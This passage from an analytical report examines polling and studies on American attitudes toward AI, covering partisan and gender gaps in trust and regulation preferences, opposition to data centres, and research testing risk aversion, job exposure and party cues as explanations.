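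Party loyalty does not fully explain these views. In 2021, under a Democratic president, Pew Research Center asked about regulating six new technologies, including facial recognition and driverless cars. For all six, most Republicans were more worried that the government would go too far, while most Democrats were more worried that it would not go far enough. Democrats' preference for regulation therefore predates the current administration. Republicans have also not become confident in the government now that their party runs it, as 61% still had little or no confidence in February 2026. CBS News similarly found Republicans divided over whether government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while most Democrats and independents doubted it.

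Republican voters also seem to separate Trump's handling of AI from his presidency as a whole. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September online poll of 1,007 likely voters, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his AI policy, with another 42% not sure. Most Democrats viewed his AI policy much as they viewed his presidency, with 86% disapproving of the policy and 10% unsure. The sample came from web panels, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the contrast between the parties.

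Trust in companies has also divided along party lines, though less sharply. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center. In 2026, the shares were 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats. The national figure was 59% in both years. Because the companies did not change hands in 2025, the change of president cannot explain this gap as directly as it might explain the gap in trust in government. It could still contribute indirectly if people associate the companies with Trump, who has embraced the industry.

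The company ratings in the Axios Harris poll are consistent with that. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. These are points on a reputation score, not percentages of people, so they cannot be compared with the other gaps here. The party difference also grew for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. For Anthropic, the difference was only 1 point. The company had publicly refused the administration's demand to lift safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute may have offset a Republican advantage that Anthropic would otherwise have shared with its competitors, or people may judge the company on other grounds, but one company's score is not enough to tell.

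In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. This seems to conflict with the Bentley-Gallup series, in which the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. That was the largest fall of any political group, although Gallup reports that Republicans remained the most trusting. Both results can be true, because people who have come to like AI more may still trust businesses less to use it responsibly. The Gallup result also need not contradict Pew's, because Republican trust could have risen after 2024 and then fallen. But it suggests that Republicans' growing confidence in the industry may already have stalled.

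### Where the parties agree

Democrats and Republicans have similar priorities for AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to both goals and to promoting innovation. The parties differed more on environmental harm and on competition with other countries. Among likely voters asked in *Trump and AI* to choose between safety and innovation, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety.

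Democrats and Republicans agree less about regulation when other countries are involved. A May poll of registered voters by Fox News (2026) found broad agreement that AI needs regulation, but about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. This split matches the parties' opposite views of the European Union as a regulator and probably has more to do with foreign policy than with AI.

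Opposition to local data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, has grown in both parties. Between the spring and summer of 2026, the share of people opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Both increases are larger than their margins of error. Most Republicans now oppose local construction, even though a Republican president favours the rapid expansion of AI.

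Neither party has a secure advantage on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll in September 2026 found that 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on the issue and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 42% of registered voters thought Democrats would do a better job on AI and 29% thought Republicans would. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far so quickly. Many voters have no firm preference, and small differences in how pollsters ask the question may determine their answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 29% named neither party on AI, more than on any of the six other issues, which included immigration and the cost of living. In the AP-NORC poll, which reported distrust of both parties as a separate answer,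 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% preferred the Republicans.

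## Studies that test why the gaps exist

Researchers have tested whether versions of the two causes Zhang and Dafoe suggested, exposure to automation and distrust of technology, explain the gender gap. The evidence on party is harder to interpret because some of the most detailed studies use data from before the party gap reversed.

### Risk and the gender gap

The most direct test is *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence* (2026), published in *PNAS Nexus* by the political scientists Beatrice Magistro and Sophie Borwein and their colleagues. They surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians on YouGov's opt-in panel in November 2023. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI, which produces text and images, outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. The scale ran from 0 to 10, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women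 think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38.

Both averages are just below the midpoint, so women were closer to neutral than to hostile. If the standard deviation was 2.5 to 3 points, as it often is on such scales, the gap was between 0.16 and 0.20 standard deviations, about the same as the adjusted gender gap in 2018.

The researchers measured risk aversion with a lottery question. Such questions offer a choice between a certain sum of money and a gamble, and people count as risk-averse if they take the certain sum when the gamble is worth at least as much on average. The researchers also compared men's and women's exposure to automation and AI at work. Women were more risk-averse and more exposed.

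Risk aversion seems to explain more of the gender gap than exposure to AI at work does. In *Women are more sceptical of AI than men*, Ulea (2026) reports that women who were willing to take risks judged AI much as men did. Fortune (2026) reports that women saw AI as riskier than men did both in jobs that AI complements and in jobs that it could automate. Differences in the kind of job people have therefore cannot fully explain the gap.

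An experiment in the same survey varied the probability that AI would have a net positive effect on employment. As that probability fell, women's support for companies adopting AI fell more sharply than men's. When the benefits were certain, the gender gap in support disappeared, according to Northeastern University (2026), Magistro's employer. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues also report that women's support for government intervention rose as the benefits became less certain, in a conference version of the study, *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*.

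This result is evidence against the idea that women simply dislike technology, since that dislike should have lowered their support even when the benefits were certain. It is weaker evidence against distrust, because some women may support AI less out of doubt that the promised jobs will appear, and the experiment removed that doubt by stipulating the outcome. In their written answers, women did express more uncertainty than men about AI's benefits and more often expected few or none.

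The experiment also does not isolate risk aversion. Lowering the chance of a good outcome makes the result less certain, but it also lowers the expected number of jobs, so people who care more about employment would react the same way as people who dislike risk. A cleaner test would hold the expected number of jobs constant and vary only the uncertainty around it.

Jones's daily survey allows a rough estimate of how much risk aversion could contribute to the gender gap. Jones asks people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and each extra point is associated with 0.20 points more support for AI on the seven-point scale. Men are 0.67 points more supportive than women. If women rated their willingness to take risks one point lower than men did, that would account for about three-tenths of the gap. To account for all of it, the difference would have to be more than three points.

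General distrust of other people can explain even less of the gap between men and women. Jones's respondents who think most people can be trusted averaged 1.11 in their support for AI, compared with 0.89 among those who think one can't be too careful. Even if every man gave the first answer and every woman the second, the resulting gap would be only a third of the real one. Distrust of technology might matter more, but Jones does not measure it.

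Whether women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's depends on which workers are compared. The economists Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis analysed data on American workers and found that women's occupations were no more exposed than men's after controlling for age, race, party and family circumstances. Among workers with similar education in the same industry, however, women's occupations were about 0.15 standard deviations more exposed. The measure estimates how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the job is at risk.

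For the same reason, exposure is a poor explanation for the education gap. Zhang and Dafoe wrote when researchers associated automation mainly with routine work, but language models affect many jobs that require a degree. Graduates work in more exposed occupations than people without any college education, yet they were more supportive of AI in 2018.

Magistro, quoted by Caltech, calls risk "a key part of the puzzle", which seems fair. Risk aversion is also a fairly stable trait, which is consistent with the gender gap lasting even as women nearly caught up with men in chatbot use.

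### Conservatism and perceived risk

Perceived risk was also an explanation for the earlier party gap. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, argued that conservatives are more sensitive to threat and therefore see AI as riskier. In their first study, 400 users of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, rated their social conservatism and how risky and how comfortable they found relying on AI. The table shows how conservatism related to the other two ratings, controlling for age, gender, income and education. A coefficient of 0.22 means that someone one standard deviation more conservative saw 0.22 standard deviations more risk.

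| Use of AI | Perceived risk | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis and treatment | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Driverless cars | 0.22 | −0.19 |
| AI in general | 0.08 (not significant) | −0.15 |

When Castelo and Ward controlled for perceived risk, conservatism no longer predicted comfort with medical AI or driverless cars. This is consistent with conservatives being uncomfortable with these uses because they see more risk in them. But people who dislike AI for some other reason may also call it risky, and Castelo and Ward acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these possibilities from correlations alone.

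Two further studies suggest that the ideological gap depends on the stakes of the task. Among 417 people who considered 27 tasks, conservatives were slightly less trusting of AI for consequential tasks (a coefficient of −0.04) but not for trivial ones. In another sample of 502, conservatism predicted how risky people thought it was for AI to drive a car (0.27), but not for it to recommend music (0.04). Castelo and Ward also tested whether arguments for medical AI that appealed to tradition, purity and patriotism would increase conservatives' support. These worked no better than arguments about fairness and care, with conservatives averaging 6.23 and 6.26 respectively on the study's measure of support.

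A lasting sensitivity to threat does not explain the party gap well, because Republicans did not remain the more worried party. Republicans' lower trust in scientists has the same weakness as an explanation. In October 2025, after the gap in concern about AI had closed, University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers still found a party difference in trust in scientists.

A narrower version of the theory could still be true. Castelo and Ward measured social conservatism rather than party, and their results were strongest for driverless cars, not for AI in general. Conservatives may still be warier of driverless cars, but Republicans and Democrats were equally optimistic about AI in medical research in 2026, which fits poorly with the medical half of the theory. Testing the narrower version would require asking the 2021 questions again. Even if the link remains, the coefficients are small enough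 for political events to outweigh them.

### Beliefs about who gains from AI

*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) examines how politicians could turn AI into a partisan issue. It argues that political messages about economic change succeed when they match what voters already believe about who wins and loses, as happened with international trade. It uses a YouGov survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians conducted between 16 and 27 November 2023. The same team ran the gender study on the same panel in the same month, so the two studies probably share respondents and should not count as independent evidence.

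After watching a short video about ChatGPT, respondents predicted what would happen when a company adopts generative AI. Eight questions covered the company's profits, demand for its products, their quality and price, and its workers' skills, wages, employment and the inequality among them. The researchers used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups by the pattern of their answers. They chose four groups, partly because adding more barely improved the model's fit.

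The largest group, which Borwein and colleagues call Substituters (37.5%), expected AI to replace workers' skills, worsen products, raise prices and lower wages, benefiting only companies. The Complementers (33.5%) expected AI to make workers better at their jobs and improve products, though many also expected less hiring. Another 17% mostly did not know what to expect, and 12% expected little change. Substituters were more likely to be women, and people who did not know what to expect were more likely to be older women with low incomes and little education. In the later Pew results, women were likewise more pessimistic than men and more often unsure.

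In the United States, Complementers were more likely to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020, and Substituters for Donald Trump. Substituters also favoured taxing and regulating AI and reducing immigration, while Complementers preferred spending on education and retraining. Borwein and colleagues suggest that politicians could redirect anxiety about AI towards immigrants, much as populist parties blamed trade and migration for earlier job losses from automation.

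The study describes the party divide as it was before the reversal. Borwein and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the Trump administration has since allied itself with the major AI companies. They expect many Republican voters to keep believing that AI replaces workers, which would leave the party's leaders more enthusiastic than its base. The survey could not test this prediction because it interviewed people only once and recorded how they had voted three years earlier.

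### Differences in work

Democrats and Republicans do different jobs, which might give them different reasons to like or fear AI. Bloom and Makridis (2026) examined this in *The Politics of AI*, using 34,749 responses from 17,369 workers in the Gallup Workforce Panel in 2024 and 2025. They counted independents with the party they had most recently named and left out people who had never named one. In late 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least a few times a week. The table shows the average gap in frequent use over the whole period, under different controls.

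| Traits held equal | Democrats minus Republicans (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
| Age, sex, race, marriage and children | 4.1 |
| Education | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Occupation | 1.6 |
| Industry | 2.3 |
| All of these | −2.1 |

Controlling for education alone removes most of the partisan gap in frequent AI use. In this sample, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a college degree, and graduates were 16 points more likely than people without any college education to use AI often. Multiplying the 27-point difference in education by the 16-point difference in use gives about 4 points, nearly the whole gap. After controlling for all the traits, Republicans are slightly more likely than Democrats to use AI often.

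But using AI at work does not necessarily mean supporting it. People often use it because their employer provides it, and Democrats were about 9 points more likely to work for an organisation that had adopted AI tools. According to the revised version of the paper by Bloom and Makridis, Democrats still led in use at work in early 2026, at 30.1% to 25%. By then, however, they were the more negative party on most questions about AI.

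Fear of job loss followed a different course from AI use. In the 2024–2025 data, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference well within sampling error. By the first quarter of 2026, the gap was 4.2 points in the revised paper, and Bloom and Makridis describe it as the only party difference that education and occupation do not explain. The mix of jobs in each party cannot have changed much in a few months, so either the same jobs came to look more vulnerable or Democrats and Republicans began to judge similar risks differently. In the Harris poll that Axios reported in May 2026, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages.

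### Why the party gap reversed

Job exposure is the weakest of the main explanations for the reversal. Democrats' occupations were only slightly more exposed to AI than Republicans' in 2024, and the difference was about the same at the end of 2025. Stable exposure could make Democrats more worried as AI improves, but it cannot explain why concern among Republicans fell between 2023 and 2025, when AI was becoming more capable of doing their jobs too.

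Some experimental evidence suggests that exposure affects opinions about policy. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models performing the main task of the workers' own occupation. The videos changed support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for redistribution. Exposure may therefore contribute to Democrats' greater demand for regulation, but Democrats' and Republicans' jobs differ too little in exposure for this to be a likely cause of a 22-point gap.

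Another possibility is that people judge AI more favourably when their own party is in power. Jones proposes this because Republicans overtook Democrats in support for AI just after Trump's election, and it also fits responses to questions about whether the government can regulate AI. But it doesn't fit 2018, when Trump was also president and Democrats were still the more supportive party. It can explain the reversal only if people have since come to associate AI more closely with the government.

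People may instead be following their leaders' positions on AI. This would explain why 2018 was different, since AI was not yet a prominent party issue, and it fits the administration's later alliance with the industry. But Battiston and colleagues found that party platforms and parties' social media posts still gave AI little attention in late 2024, when they ran their study. If so, Republicans had few positions from their leaders to follow when they overtook Democrats that December.

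Republican voters have not followed Trump on every issue, as their opposition to local data centres shows. A poll by the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, found that Trump voters in Republican-leaning states would oppose Republican candidates who push to accelerate the technology. Voters in the poll also agreed more with a statement by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator critical of the AI industry, than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. These results deserve some caution because they come from an advocacy group. Still, Republican leaders disagree about AI, so voters who follow them can end up on either side.

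The most plausible account, which combines the two political explanations, is that AI became linked with Trump and his allies around the 2024 election, and people's feelings about him then affected their views of it. The surveys cannot separate the effect of his position on AI from the effect of his being president, because both changed the political meaning of AI at about the same time. A Democratic president who wanted to slow AI down would provide a better test. If Democrats still became more favourable to AI, that would suggest that which party holds the presidency matters most, while continued wariness would suggest that they follow their leaders' positions.

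An experiment could test this sooner by showing everyone the same statement about AI and randomly attributing it to Trump, a leading Democrat or nobody. If Republicans became more favourable to AI only when the statement was attributed to Trump, that would be direct evidence of a party cue, a signal of where one's own side stands. No published experiment appears to have tested support for AI this way.

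The study by Battiston and colleagues comes closest to testing why the gaps exist. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and randomly assigned them to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement at all. The statements came from fictitious politicians without party labels. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

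These statements also brought people's views closer together. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who started with positive beliefs about the technology, and the optimistic one on people who started with negative beliefs. Arguments alone therefore seem unlikely to have driven the parties apart, unless Democrats and Republicans were hearing different ones. In ordinary life they often do, and they usually know who is speaking, which this experiment concealed.

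A newer experiment will not settle the matter. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) registered a plan to have some participants think about their economic group and others about their cultural group before answering questions on AI. The registry listed no results in September 2026, and the design does not vary party labels or who holds office. With 600 to 800 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about half a standard deviation in how the two kinds of group respond, which is more than twice the adjusted party gap of 2018.
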